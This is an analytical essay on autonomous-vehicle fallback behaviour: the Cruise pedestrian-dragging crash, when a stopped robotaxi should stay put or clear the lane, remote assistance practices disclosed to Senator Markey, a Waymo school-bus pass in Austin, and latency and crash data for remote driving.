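After a collision, Cruise's software treated anything that was not a vehicle as a pedestrian, so the car pulled over even though the software already allowed for having hit a person. A better classifier would not have helped, because the error was in the design, which let a car drive away from a possible injury based on a guess about where the contact had been. Exponent noted that an alert human driver would have known that something had happened and would not have continued without checking.

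In the waiting rule, a collision with a person greatly raises *A*, because the person may still be under the car. If it raises *A* from 6 to 60 while *H* stays at 2, the acceptable wait in front of the fire station goes from half a minute to more than 7 minutes. In the Cruise crash, a remote worker connected within 5 seconds. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) adds that the car had sent a request for guidance but set off about 0.05 seconds after stopping, long before anyone could reply. Holding still for a minute would have inconvenienced other drivers very little and spared the woman the dragging, though not the injuries from the two collisions. When the city's emergency crews arrived after about 8 minutes, they used the car's link to ask the remote center to keep it in place while they freed her.

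It is unclear whether the remote staff would have approved a pullover if asked. One of them later recalled seeing the pedestrian flung onto the hood and hearing the bumps, and it is hard to imagine that person saying yes. But the company's remote assistance team classed the crash as a minor collision, and on that basis Cruise's incident team in San Francisco gave it a low severity rating 20 minutes after the event. Someone asked for a quick yes or no on pulling over after a "minor collision" might have agreed. The answer would have depended heavily on how the question was worded and whether the operator received the video before having to respond.

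Koopman concludes that a car should not move after a detected collision until it is clear where every nearby pedestrian and cyclist is, including anyone who might be underneath. He thinks a brief wait for remote assistance is justified, even under public pressure to keep roads clear. He suspects that this pressure shaped the design, since San Francisco had spent months complaining about Cruise cars that blocked traffic. If he is right, the effort to keep traffic moving contributed to a more serious harm.

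Koopman and Exponent disagree more sharply about the first impact. The woman landed in the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her, and Exponent calculated that the car would have barely avoided her if it had braked at that moment. It sent its braking command about half a second later. Exponent thinks a reasonable human driver probably could not have stopped in time either. Koopman replies that the car had been tracking the woman and the Nissan as their paths converged, and that it kept accelerating while she was in the crosswalk in front of it. This disagreement matters for judging whether the car drove well, but not for the argument about the second movement.

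Outsiders can't fully check Exponent's analysis because large parts of the published version are blacked out, particularly the pages on the car's response after the collision. Quinn Emanuel did not interview regulators, and its remit did not include the safety of the cars. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports put Cruise in the best possible light. But the main facts of the dragging are easier to believe because they are unfavorable to Cruise, which paid for the reports.

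Cruise lost its California permit on October 24, mostly because of how it had described the crash. By the morning after the crash, more than 100 employees knew that the car had dragged the woman. Staff played the full video to regulators but didn't point out the dragging, waiting instead for questions, and internet problems probably kept some officials from seeing it properly. The press team kept telling reporters that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after the impact. In November, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. According to Insurance Journal (2023), the recall covered cases where a car might pull over after a collision instead of staying stopped.

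### Is a stopped car a safe car?

The Cruise crash is a reason for a stopped car to stay still. Tandon and colleagues argue the opposite, that in complex, time-critical settings "stopping is not equivalent to safety". Their evidence is a table of 11 public incidents, including the blocked ambulance in Austin and one in which about ten robotaxis stopped together in San Francisco's North Beach and blocked its narrow streets.

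The cases in the table show that stopping can cause harm without a collision, so a company's safety case is wrong if it counts a stop as the end of the danger.

The table is a much weaker guide to what cars should do instead. Five of its 11 rows come from a single California State Assembly hearing. One row concerns a food delivery robot, and four describe vehicles that moved when they should have stopped or stayed put, including one that drove through emergency scenes and into downed wires and another that drove away from police during a traffic stop. The other six are about driverless cars that stopped badly.

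One of the four is the Cruise crash. Tandon and colleagues describe a car that ran over a pedestrian and came to a sudden stop, "which in the end caused more harm". But Exponent's timeline shows that the extra harm came after the stop, when the car set off again. The mistake matters because this is the most serious injury in their collection, and it supports staying stopped.

Tandon and colleagues call their incidents a small sample and complain, fairly, that no central body collects such reports. But even a much larger collection of public incidents would include almost no stops that prevented a crash, because those usually produce nothing anyone would write down, while a bad stop produces a traffic jam, a news story and perhaps a hearing. Tandon and colleagues accept that stopping effectively reduces the immediate risk of a crash. To weigh the crashes prevented against the disruption caused,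 we would need to know how often cars stop as a fallback, how many of those stops block somebody, and how many crashes would have happened without them. The companies could supply the first two numbers from their logs. Estimating the third would require the kind of replay that Waymo uses to judge takeovers, and would have the same weaknesses.

Severity also matters, because a collision at 30 mph can kill, while a stall that holds up twenty drivers for five minutes is a nuisance. A fleet could therefore cause many pointless stops for every serious crash it prevented and still do more good than harm, as long as few of the stops delayed a crew on its way to an emergency. Those few would do most of the harm, so a fixed rule for uncertain situations, whether always to stop or always to keep going, is a poor idea.

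Tandon and colleagues want cars to take instructions from people on the street. This could shorten the wait more than any improvement in a control room, because a police officer standing next to the car can see the scene and answer within seconds. They cite a system that recognized traffic controllers' gestures almost 97 percent of the time, in about 0.6 seconds, and they report that some commercial robotaxis already respond to police gestures. But the system was tested in controlled conditions on a limited set of standard gestures, so the result is weak evidence that a car could understand an officer waving a flashlight in smoke. The car also has to decide who counts as an officer, and its software must be strict enough to prevent abuse without being so strict that the car stays where it is.

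### Clearing the lane first

A stopped car can make waiting less harmful by driving a few meters out of the way by itself and asking its question from there. Suppose that waiting causes 8 units of expected harm per minute where the car stopped and 0.5 after it pulls over, and that the short move itself has an expected harm of 1 unit. Moving then reduces the total expected harm if the wait would otherwise have lasted more than 8 seconds. If there is nobody in the way and the sensors are working, moving first is clearly right.

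Cruise had designed its cars along these lines for mechanical and software faults. Its 2022 safety report, which Exponent reproduces in part, describes three responses, depending on how much driving ability remains. After each of them, a person has to deal with the stopped car. With a moderate fault, the car pulls over at the side of the road, parks, turns on its flashers and waits for a crew to collect it. If it has lost part of its main driving software, it switches to a simpler system and slows to a stop while steering away from places such as intersections. It stops quickly in its own lane only when the main system has failed completely.

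The scheme fits the Stanford commentary's proposal that a car should leave the active lanes unless a fault or the road prevents it. It depends on the software correctly assessing what the car can still do. That assessment is more reliable after a power supply failure, which appears in the car's diagnostics, than after a collision with something the car could not identify, when it may not detect a person under the bumper. After the October crash, a short move, which usually does little harm, was the most dangerous thing the car could do.

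What a stopped car does by default should probably depend on why it stopped. After a fault or a confusing road layout, a car whose sensors still work can clear the lane and then ask for help. After any contact that might involve a person, it should stay still and ask first, even if that blocks the street, and the company should answer these calls before all others. A false alarm from a plastic bag or a traffic cone would then block the street unnecessarily for a minute or so, which seems acceptable.

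Neither default helps on a street where there is nowhere to pull over. Kröger and Brettin suggest limiting the operating domain to exclude places where a car's fallback stop would leave it in an unacceptable position, even if it can handle the driving there. They have private cars in mind, and the restriction might be tolerable for many of those. A robotaxi company that followed it strictly would have to avoid narrow streets with no free curb space, which are often where passengers want to go in an old city center.

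## Remote assistance: a distant person answers the car's question

Asking a distant person is worthwhile only if the answer is quick and right. Most of what outsiders know about the speed and accuracy of these answers comes from an inquiry that Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, opened in February 2026. He sent 14 questions to seven companies: Waymo, Zoox, Tesla, Motional, May Mobility, Nuro and the driverless truck company Aurora. His office published the replies in one file, which opens with Interiano (2026), *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. The companies wrote their replies for a critical senator, and nobody has independently checked most of their claims.

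### One request, step by step

SAE International's definition of remote assistance, as Shi and colleagues quote it, covers help for a system that "encounters a situation it cannot manage". According to Waymo's reply, its software also requests help when a scene is ambiguous and more context might be useful, even if it could confidently continue alone. The request goes to an available agent certified for that kind of question, who returns to a common pool afterward. Some questions have little to do with driving, such as whether the car is empty or clean.

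According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), the agent sees live video from the exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what the software has detected around the car. The agent can also rewind the video, which helps when joining partway through a scene. Zoox gives its agents the sounds the car picks up and the software's next planned actions. Motional's agents get data from the exterior sensors and cameras but no view or sound from the cabin.

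In the simplest case, a remote agent confirms the car's interpretation of the scene. At a construction site with oddly placed cones, for example, a Waymo car may send a question about which lane the cones are meant to close. The agent can also mark a lane as closed or ask the car to use a particular lane. In the hardest cases, the agent draws a suggested path. NextDraft's *Me and My RC* quotes a New York Times description of this at Zoox, where a short message appears in a small colored window and a technician uses the mouse to draw a line around the construction zone.

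Motional's cars more often propose the plan. In a crowded pickup area, the car stops, sends its plan and the context, and waits for the agent to approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes in a row to get past the blockage. May Mobility's agents can approve choices that take the car outside its "pre-approved driving behavior". A careless approval of this kind can do more damage because it gives the car permission as well as information.

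The car then checks the answer against its own sensors before acting. Waymo describes a car that delayed taking an agent's suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter that route. When the road cleared, the car backed up to make room, the agent proposed merging again, and the car merged. Waymo says it tests whether the software can refuse unsafe paths before every release. All seven companies claim some version of this check, including Tesla, which describes a "safety envelope" around remote commands.

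Tesla nevertheless gives its staff much more power than the others. They can nudge a car forward or backward, reboot its systems and, as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). The newsletter Changing Lanes reports that remote operators at the Chinese companies Baidu and WeRide can also drive the cars. Waymo has a tool that would let a US agent prompt a stopped car to creep at 2 mph from a travel lane on a fast road onto the shoulder, but the company says it has never used the tool outside training.

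### When no answer comes

A Waymo car keeps making its own decisions while a remote agent looks at the scene. Waymo says its software resolves the vast majority of requests for help before an agent answers. Motional's cars typically ask for help when they are stopped or moving very slowly, so they have less opportunity to solve the problem by driving on.

The companies say more about lost connections than about slow responses from remote staff. If the connection fails, cars from Waymo, Zoox, Motional and Nuro should reach a safe state by themselves, usually by pulling over or stopping. Aurora's trucks should carry out a safe maneuver, such as leaving the freeway, if a specialist does not respond for any reason. If nobody can solve a Motional car's problem remotely, the car stays where it is, and the company may send someone out to it.

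*Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) points out that these fallbacks assume the car can get off the road without the guidance it has just asked for. That is often reasonable, since a car that cannot interpret some cones can usually still pull over before it reaches them. It is much less reasonable when the car is wedged across a narrow street and needs help finding a way out.

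Even with a good connection, a car has to wait for help if every agent is busy. Zoox says it monitors how busy its agents are and can take robotaxis out of service, call in more staff or move work to another center. Those steps suit a gradual rise in demand better than a sudden one, such as the surge of requests during San Francisco's power outage in December 2025.

### Who answers, and from where

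Waymo is the only one of the seven companies that uses overseas agents, and the only one that told Markey how many agents it has on duty.

| Company | Where the agents work | Reported one-way delay over the network |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | Median 150 ms in the US, 250 ms from abroad |
| Zoox | Several US centers | Worst case 333 ms |
| Motional | Las Vegas | 300 ms from car to agent, 80 ms back |
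| May Mobility | Ann Arbor, Michigan | 100 to 140 ms, worst case 500 ms |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Austin and Palo Alto | Not given |
| Aurora | Coppell, Texas, and Pittsburgh | Not given |

Some of these figures come from the companies' letters and others from later messages to Markey's staff. They are not directly comparable, since Waymo reports a median and Zoox's only published figure is a worst case.

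Waymo has roughly 70 agents on duty, half of them in the United States. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the fleet provides more than 400,000 rides and drives over four million miles a week. The ratio of about 43 cars per agent is a poor measure of workload, because an agent who answers one question every ten minutes could serve hundreds of cars, while one who has to draw long detours could serve fewer than five.

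Waymo's figures put an upper limit on how much help its cars can be getting. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week, or about 106 seconds for each of 400,000 weekly rides. The real figure must be well below that, because agents can't be busy every second if cars are to get quick answers. Even so, the limit is consistent with agents answering several short questions on every trip, or with most trips needing no help.

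### What the companies would not disclose

Markey asked each company how often its cars request help and how often the answer changes what the car does. All seven refused to answer. Waymo called the numbers trade secrets that would show competitors how its engineering was progressing. It also argued that the number of requests is not material to judging the software, because the car usually resolves the problem itself before a person responds.

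That objection is fair for counts of requests, but it does not apply to the other number Markey wanted, the share of sessions in which a human's input changed the driving plan. That number would leave out every question the car resolved alone. May Mobility objected that companies have no standard way of counting, so their figures would not be comparable and could mislead. A regulator could fix this by writing a standard definition.

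The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has already required one company to report remote assistance. NHTSA (2025) gave Zoox permission to demonstrate its robotaxis, which do not meet all the federal standards for ordinary cars, on condition that the company report every "unplanned input" each month. The term includes any confirmation, assistance or guidance from a remote assistant at a time or place not planned before the trip. Zoox also had to notify the agency when a car was stuck in a travel lane for more than two minutes and could not proceed without outside help. The permission ran until August 4, 2026. Zoox therefore had to give NHTSA the data needed to work out the count that it would not give a senator.

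Motional came closest to answering. It says unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6 percent now, but it did not disclose the totals. If the number of other interactions stayed the same, the total fell by nearly nine-tenths, which would be a great improvement. If the total stayed the same, interactions about everything else rose more than ninefold.

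Markey also asked about any crash or near miss that remote assistance had contributed to. Motional said it had none. Aurora replied that its specialists only give advice, which does not answer the question. Waymo declined to answer, citing confidentiality, in a letter dated February 17. Five weeks earlier, one of its agents had given a wrong answer about a school bus.

### Milliseconds on the network, seconds in the mind

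Markey's question about latency covered both the time from a car's request until a human begins to deal with it and the time from the human's input until the car acts. Most of the figures he received cover only how long data takes to cross the network. But Waymo said that the average time from request to answer, including the time an agent takes to look and respond, is "a matter of seconds".

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey stresses that Waymo's delay is two-thirds higher for overseas staff than for domestic staff. The gap is 0.1 seconds each way, or 0.2 seconds for the round trip. If an agent takes 5 seconds to understand a scene and reply, a car crossing at 30 mph (48 km/h) travels 67 meters in that time and less than 3 meters more because the agent is in Manila rather than Michigan. The senator's staff acknowledge that no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous latency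 for remote assistance. The 300-millisecond threshold they cite comes from research on remote driving.

Even a short network delay can matter when a scene is changing. Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who studies remote supervision at George Mason University, describes a Waymo operator who told a car to turn left on a light that was yellow in the video feed but already red on the street. Axios' *Future of Mobility* (2026) summarizes her argument that robotaxi companies are repeating the military's early mistakes with drones, including poor connections. A faster connection would help, but the video can become just as outdated while the operator decides what to do. The better remedy is for the car to check the light itself at the moment it moves.

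Waymo's average also combines quick looks into an empty cabin with paths around a crash, and it does not show how long the slowest answers take, which matters most here. Waymo scores its agents on handling time, and Motional records how long its agents take to connect and to resolve a request, so both companies could publish the full range of times.

If answers usually arrive within seconds, asking is the better choice almost everywhere under the waiting rule from the previous section. Even in front of the fire station, where the limit was half a minute, a car would have time to ask. The outcome then depends mainly on whether the agent is right.

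### How well a distant person understands the scene

A remote agent starts with less information than a driver sitting in the car. They have not been on the trip, cannot see past the edge of the picture, and may have been helping another car in another city a moment earlier. They also have to take in the scene, choose an answer and enter it before the car receives it.

Experiments on remote helpers often use machines other than cars. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), Jiang, Sikka and colleagues asked 27 people to supervise a simulated tracked robot exploring four tunnels. In each tunnel, the robot ran into trouble, such as a dead end or a steep slope, at a point the researchers had chosen. Participants could step in once by marking points on the map for the robot to drive to. Everyone saw the same recorded run until they stepped in, so the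 researchers could compare when different people acted.

The 11 novices stepped in significantly earlier than the 11 participants with moderate experience and the 5 experienced ones. Novices reacted to visible cues, such as the robot stalling near a wall, while people who knew the robot gave it more time to recover. The groups also placed their waypoints differently. The statistical analysis seems to treat all 108 runs as independent, though they came from only 27 people, so it probably overstates how certain the differences are. The participants also watched each run from the start, unlike a Waymo agent, and the timing result matters less for a service where the car decides when to ask for help. Still, a remote helper who does not know the car well probably faces a similar problem and may misjudge what it can manage alone.

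Cummings warns that supervisors become bored when little happens and overwhelmed when a lot does. Waymo tries to limit both by keeping interactions short and letting agents log out whenever they are tired. May Mobility requires a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts, day or night. No US regulation sets the qualifications for these jobs, according to Cummings, so each company makes its own rules on working hours and breaks.

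### The help that leaves no record

When remote assistance works, a car hesitates at some cones, an agent clicks on a lane, and the car drives on. Nobody reports these successes, so without the companies' logs, outsiders cannot say how many blocked streets the agents prevent each day. Even in a letter asking NHTSA to investigate the companies, Markey (2026) accepts that remote assistants are "not inherently unsafe" and may be an important backup.

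A remote agent helped after a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, California. The car was braking from 17 mph (27 km/h), and the student fell, then walked to the curb with minor injuries. The car stopped in its lane. According to the NTSB, an agent in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later directed the car to the curb, where it stayed until the police arrived. The Cruise crash in San Francisco suggests a similar order, in which the car stops, a person checks the scene, and the car then clears the lane.

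Waymo's reply to Markey describes a different design, in which the software alerts an operator to confirm a collision but should pull over "with or without this confirmation". Cruise's car was pulling over after a collision when it dragged the woman beneath it. Waymo may well have safeguards that Cruise lacked, but it does not explain in the letter how the car makes sure nobody is underneath before it moves.

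### The school bus in Austin

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals. By December 2025, Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles that month. A few weeks later, a remote agent made a mistake. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the sequence of events.

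At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, in clear weather, a bus stopped in the right westbound lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. The street has two through lanes each way and no divider. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it.

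The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth car passed the bus, in the eastbound lane to the Waymo car's right. An agent in Novi answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody was hurt.

The car had already done the right thing when it asked. If it had waited until the bus drove off, it would have obeyed the law and briefly delayed a few drivers, so the human help made the outcome worse.

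Markey's report raises the possibility that the agent had no US driver's license or saw outdated video. Neither explanation seems likely. The agent was in Michigan, where Waymo's agents must be licensed, and a parked bus with its arms out would look the same in video delayed by a quarter of a second. The picture may have been blurred or badly framed, or the agent may have glanced at it too quickly, or seen other cars passing and assumed the signals were off. The NTSB has published only preliminary findings and has not determined the cause.

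The agent's error also does not explain Waymo's wider trouble with school buses. Waymo issued a software recall to address the earlier passes, and the NTSB is investigating another pass from March 25, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*.

### When the car and the agent disagree

At a Senate hearing in February 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, called an agent's answer "just one additional input". Victor Tangermann, an editor at the news site Futurism, objects in *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention* (2026) that agents still make major decisions about where a car goes next. In Austin, the agent's answer was decisive, as his objection would suggest.

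The companies promise that a car will reject dangerous advice, which is plausible when its sensors can measure the danger. If an agent draws a path through a cyclist, the software detects the cyclist and waits. But the path past the bus was physically clear. The flashing lights and stop arms meant that a child might step out, and the software had asked the agent to judge what they meant. Either the car had no independent assessment strong enough to overrule the agent's answer, or its designers did not let it use one.

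A car could instead treat the reply as evidence and combine it with what its sensors suggest. Zoox's *Senior/Staff Motion Planning Engineer, Teleguidance*, a job notice, describes something of this sort when it speaks of fusing "human sensor" data into the car's planning. Let *p* be the software's probability that the signals are active before the agent replies, and *p′* the probability after a "No". Bayes' rule gives

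$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{P(\text{No} \mid \text{active})}{P(\text{No} \mid \text{not active})}$$

In an example with invented numbers, the software initially puts the probability that a bus's signals are active at 90 percent. Agents wrongly answer "No" for 2 percent of buses with active signals and correctly answer "No" for 98 percent of the others. After one "No", the probability drops to about 16 percent, and a car that simply acts on the more likely possibility would go.

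The car should still wait, because passing an active bus is much worse than waiting needlessly behind an inactive one. If it is 100 times as bad, the car should go only when the probability that the bus is active is below about 1 percent. A second agent who independently answered "No" would lower that probability to about 0.4 percent, which is low enough. But two agents watching the same blurred video are not independent, so a second "No" would lower it by less.

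When the car's first impression is weaker, one answer from the remote agent can be enough to override it. That works well in ordinary cases, where the agent is better than the software at recognizing an empty bag or guessing which lane some cones are meant to close. The car's judgment should generally prevail on whether something is in its path right now, and the agent's on what a strange scene means. Where a wrong "go" could kill someone, the car should need more evidence to go than to stay. One of NHTSA's conditions for Zoox similarly favored stopping. It required an attentive assistant to be ready at all times to make each car stop, stay stopped or pull over, but it didn't require that the assistant be able to send a car forward.

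### Do approvals become automatic?

An agent who handles hundreds of requests in which the car's plan was fine may start approving plans without checking them. The Uber operator in Tempe showed the same complacency, having stopped watching a system that usually worked. Scoring agents partly on speed, as Waymo does, could make this worse. Motional can also use plans that agents have reviewed to train its software. If the reviews are careless, the software learns from its own unchecked plans as though a person had confirmed them.

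The companies can reply that they test for this. Waymo samples its agents' answers, withdraws certification immediately after a mistake and recertifies everyone every six months. Tesla audits random cases and takes agents off duty for coaching if they chose wrongly. Many requests also can't be answered by habit. For example, the answer to "which lane do these cones close?" changes from site to site.

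Yes-or-no questions are more vulnerable to habitual answers, and an average accuracy score can hide the problem. If 95 out of every 100 school-bus prompts concern buses with their signals off, an agent who always answers "No" is right 95 percent of the time but wrong about every bus with its signals on. Nothing published shows that this happened in Austin, and a single wrong answer isn't enough to tell habit from an honest misreading. Companies could test for habitual answers by adding recorded scenes with known answers to the live queue, including many buses with their stop arms out, and counting errors separately for the dangerous cases. Waymo already trains its agents on playback of real events, so it has recordings to use.

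## Remote driving: a distant person steers the car

A remote assistant can answer a car's question, but the car must then be able to drive itself. Sometimes the software cannot find a way out of a dead end even with a hint, or does not move the car at all, so somebody has to drive it. A crew may take a long time to arrive, so some companies let a person in a control room steer the car over the mobile network.

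### Who plans, who steers and who is driving

Shi and colleagues propose that a remote person is driving when the car feeds their input straight to its controllers or actuators. That person takes over everything the software was doing, including choosing the path, avoiding collisions and watching the road constantly while the car is moving. A remote assistant, by contrast, may approve a maneuver and turn to the next car, as long as the first car stays within its operating domain.

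The car can still help the remote driver by drawing a suggested path over the camera picture, which the driver follows by hand and can leave where necessary. Lane keeping or adaptive cruise control can stay on. Shi and colleagues also allow for a controller in the car that blocks steering inputs that would cause a collision, and for a speed limit that falls as objects get closer.

Remote assistance comes close to driving when it takes the car outside its operating domain. If an assistant tells the car that an area is drivable, the car may ignore an object it had already detected there. The car can then no longer avoid collisions reliably, so Shi and colleagues say the assistant must keep watching. The assistant is doing part of a driver's job over the same network link, without using the pedals.

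German law treats remote assistance and remote driving separately. Under its level 4 rules, an operator called the "technical supervisor" approves or suggests maneuvers. Shi and colleagues class this operator as a remote assistant because the car must check each suggestion and refuse it if it would endanger somebody. Germany has allowed remote driving on public roads only since December 2025, under a separate ordinance that runs for five years.

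### Where the delay comes from

Video of the street reaches a remote driver late, and the car takes more time to respond to the driver's commands. The table breaks this delay into steps. The times are invented but plausible, and they add up to a quarter of a second, not counting the driver's reaction time.

| Step | Example time |
|---|---|
| The camera captures a frame | 20 ms |
| The car's computer compresses it | 30 ms |
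| The frame travels up to the network and on to the control room | 80 ms |
| The workstation unpacks and displays it | 40 ms |
| The driver notices, decides and moves | 1,500 ms |
| The command travels back to the car | 30 ms |
| The brakes or steering respond | 50 ms |

In this example, the picture is already 170 ms old when it appears on the screen. Video takes longer to reach the remote driver than a steering command takes to reach the car because video contains far more data. Motional's figures for remote assistance also show a longer delay from the car than back to it.

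In 250 ms, a car travels about 3.5 meters at 50 km/h and about 2 meters at 30 km/h. The next table adds the driver's 1.5-second reaction time and the braking distance at 7 m/s², using the stopping-distance formula from the section on moving cars.

| Speed | Distance in 250 ms | Distance in the driver's 1.5 s | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mph (3 km/h) | 0.2 m | 1.3 m | 0.1 m | 1.6 m |
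| 10 mph (16 km/h) | 1.1 m | 6.7 m | 1.4 m | 9 m |
| 30 km/h | 2.1 m | 12.5 m | 5.0 m | 20 m |
| 50 km/h | 3.5 m | 20.8 m | 13.8 m | 38 m |

In a single emergency stop at 50 km/h, network delay adds only 3.5 meters to the 35 that a driver in the car would need. The assumed 1.5-second reaction time is much less certain, because a remote driver also has to be looking at the right part of the screen.

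### Steering with an old picture

Delay does more damage to steering than to a single stop, because a driver steers by making a correction, watching its effect and correcting again. A simple model shows how this goes wrong. Let *y* be the car's sideways distance from the line it should follow. The driver sees *y* as it was τ seconds ago and steers so that the gap closes at a rate proportional to what they see:

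$$\frac{dy}{dt} = -k\,y(t-\tau)$$

Here *k* measures how strongly the driver corrects. With no delay, the car returns smoothly to its line however large *k* is. With a delay *τ*, the outcome depends on the product *kτ*. Up to about 0.37, the car still returns without overshooting. Between 0.37 and 1.57, it overshoots and weaves before settling. Above 1.57, each swing is larger than the last.

A driver with a longer delay therefore has to correct more gently. If a person in the driver's seat has a lag of half a second and the remote link adds a quarter of a second, the quickest smooth correction takes 50% longer. During each 0.75-second lag, the car travels about 10 meters at 50 km/h but only 0.7 meters at 2 mph. Real drivers look ahead and start turning before a bend, so the model overstates the effect of the delay on a road they can see clearly. It is more accurate when something unexpected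 pushes the car off course.

Variation in the delay (jitter) makes this harder. People can get used to a steady lag by steering slightly early, but they cannot time this correctly if the lag keeps changing. A workstation can even out the lag by holding every frame until the slower ones have had time to arrive, but this makes the delay longer throughout. Slowing the car down is another remedy. Brettin, who worked with Kröger on the stopping cases discussed earlier, and his co-authors describe a scheme by the researchers Neumeier and Facchi that plans routes only through areas with adequate network performance and lowers the car's speed when performance drops.

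### When the connection drops

In the worst case, the picture freezes and the car receives no commands. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that no company can rule this out. A car can have two network connections, but the company that runs it doesn't control the cell towers or how busy they are.

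The obvious response to a lost connection is to brake in a straight line, but several of the same researchers concluded in an earlier simulation study that this was unsafe under their assumptions. They modeled a remotely driven car that loses its connection on a city street with another vehicle behind it, and varied how hard the car braked and how fast the following driver reacted. They found a high probability of a rear-end collision even when the car braked no harder than a person would. By simple arithmetic, if the car brakes from 50 km/h at 7 m/s², and the driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at 5 m/s², that driver must have been at least 26 meters back to avoid a collision. Many drivers in town follow more closely than that.

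If a remotely driven car loses its connection, its automated driving system could handle the stop, but Brettin and colleagues see a paradox in this. Suppose a car calls a remote driver at a construction site and loses the connection halfway through. If the site is inside the system's operating domain, the car should not have needed the remote driver. If it is outside, the company is relying on software in conditions it was not designed for, and nobody knows what the car will do.

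They propose giving remote operation its own operating domain. A person may drive or assist the car remotely only where the car could reach an adequate minimal risk condition by itself, without a connection. A dedicated system that only has to bring the car to a good stop, not complete a trip, might do this. In their example, on a highway with an 80 km/h limit, the automated driving system handles dry weather, and the remote driver takes over in rain because the stopping system also works in rain. Neither system can handle snow, so an authority might permit the service in summer and refuse it in winter.

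Under this rule, a company has to base its safety case on hardware and software in the car, though maps of good network coverage still help it run a smooth service. The rule also makes remote driving less attractive as a shortcut, because a company that hoped to replace difficult automation with a person at a screen would have to build a good part of that automation anyway. Brettin and colleagues concede that a car able to stop itself safely with no human to fall back on is a level 4 system, and that building one is hard.

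The paradox is weaker than the researchers make it sound. A car that cannot interpret some cones can usually still stop before it reaches them, and the proposal for a dedicated stopping system depends on this difference between driving on and stopping. The paper is conceptual, and the researchers did not build the system or measure how often a connection fails. They had submitted it to a journal, but it had not yet been published there. One of them works for Vay, a Berlin company that operates remotely driven cars. The rule would restrict such a company, but it would also spare it from having to prove that a mobile network is reliable enough.

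Their main point holds despite these objections. The German ordinance on remote driving requires a function that performs a minimal risk maneuver but doesn't specify its design, so a manufacturer could propose plain braking. A British guide to remote operation from the standards body BSI calls for the car to be able to drive itself through this maneuver, and its drafters describe a straight-line stop as "unlikely to be a low-risk manoeuvre in many driving scenarios".

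### Walking pace, from a standstill

Almost all of these difficulties are smaller when the car starts from a stop and moves slowly. If a car loses its connection at 2 mph and brakes, it stops within centimeters and is again stationary in a street, as it was before the remote driver connected. At 10 mph, the driver behind in the earlier example would need a gap of about 7 meters instead of 26.

A stopped car is not about to hit anything, so the remote driver also has time to look at every camera, ask someone on the street and plan the whole move before touching the controls, though this makes the wait longer.

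The operating-domain argument applies less strongly at this speed, but the remote driver should still move the car only along a path where it could stop at any point without making things worse. Backing out of a dead end usually meets this condition, but crossing tram tracks to reach a parking bay does not, because a lost connection could leave the car on the rails.

A sudden hazard offers none of these advantages. Usually no remote driver is watching when it appears, so someone has to connect first. In the Cruise crash, remote staff connected quickly, within 5 seconds, but a car at 50 km/h covers nearly 70 meters in that time. A company could have a remote driver watching each moving car, but it would need one person per car, and according to the second table, that person would still stop the car later than a driver in the seat.

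Tesla's 10 mph cap on remote driving follows this logic, as does the 2 mph speed of Waymo's recovery function, which has not been used so far. Waymo's function also limits the agent to fixed steering angles. Services like Vay's differ because a person may drive the entire trip remotely, at normal traffic speeds if the rules allow. Brettin and colleagues think German rules could permit up to 80 km/h. At that speed, a car travels 5.6 meters in 250 ms, and a poor fallback stop can kill someone.

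### Five collisions at low speed

Remote drivers still make mistakes at low speed, though the low speed limits the harm. Tesla's robotaxi reports to NHTSA include at least five collisions that happened after a remote operator took control. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*, summarizing a count by the electric-car news site Electrek, gives five out of 36 reports in the data NHTSA released in September 2026.

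| When and where | What the remote operator was doing | What the car hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | Moving a car that would not go forward | A metal fence, after climbing a curb | 8 mph (13 km/h) |
| January 2026, Austin | Helping with navigation | A construction barricade | 9 mph (14 km/h) |
| May 2026, Houston | Getting out of a dead-end road | A tree stump on a grassy slope | 2 mph (3 km/h) |
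| August 2026, Dallas | Moving on between a concrete mixer truck and a parked SUV | The SUV | 0.4 mph (0.6 km/h) |
| August 2026, Austin | Driving along an alley between a utility pole and a dumpster | The dumpster | 1 mph (1.6 km/h) |

The details come from Tesla's own descriptions, and no outside investigator has published an account of any of the five crashes. According to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*, the first crash caused a minor injury that did not need hospital care. The car had no passengers, so the injured person was presumably the safety monitor on board. Nobody was hurt in the other four.

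In Tesla's account of the July crash, partly quoted in *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators* (2026), the operator "gradually increased vehicle speed" and turned left. In its account of the May crash, quoted in Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026), the operator "made contact with a hidden tree stump" while trying to recover the car.

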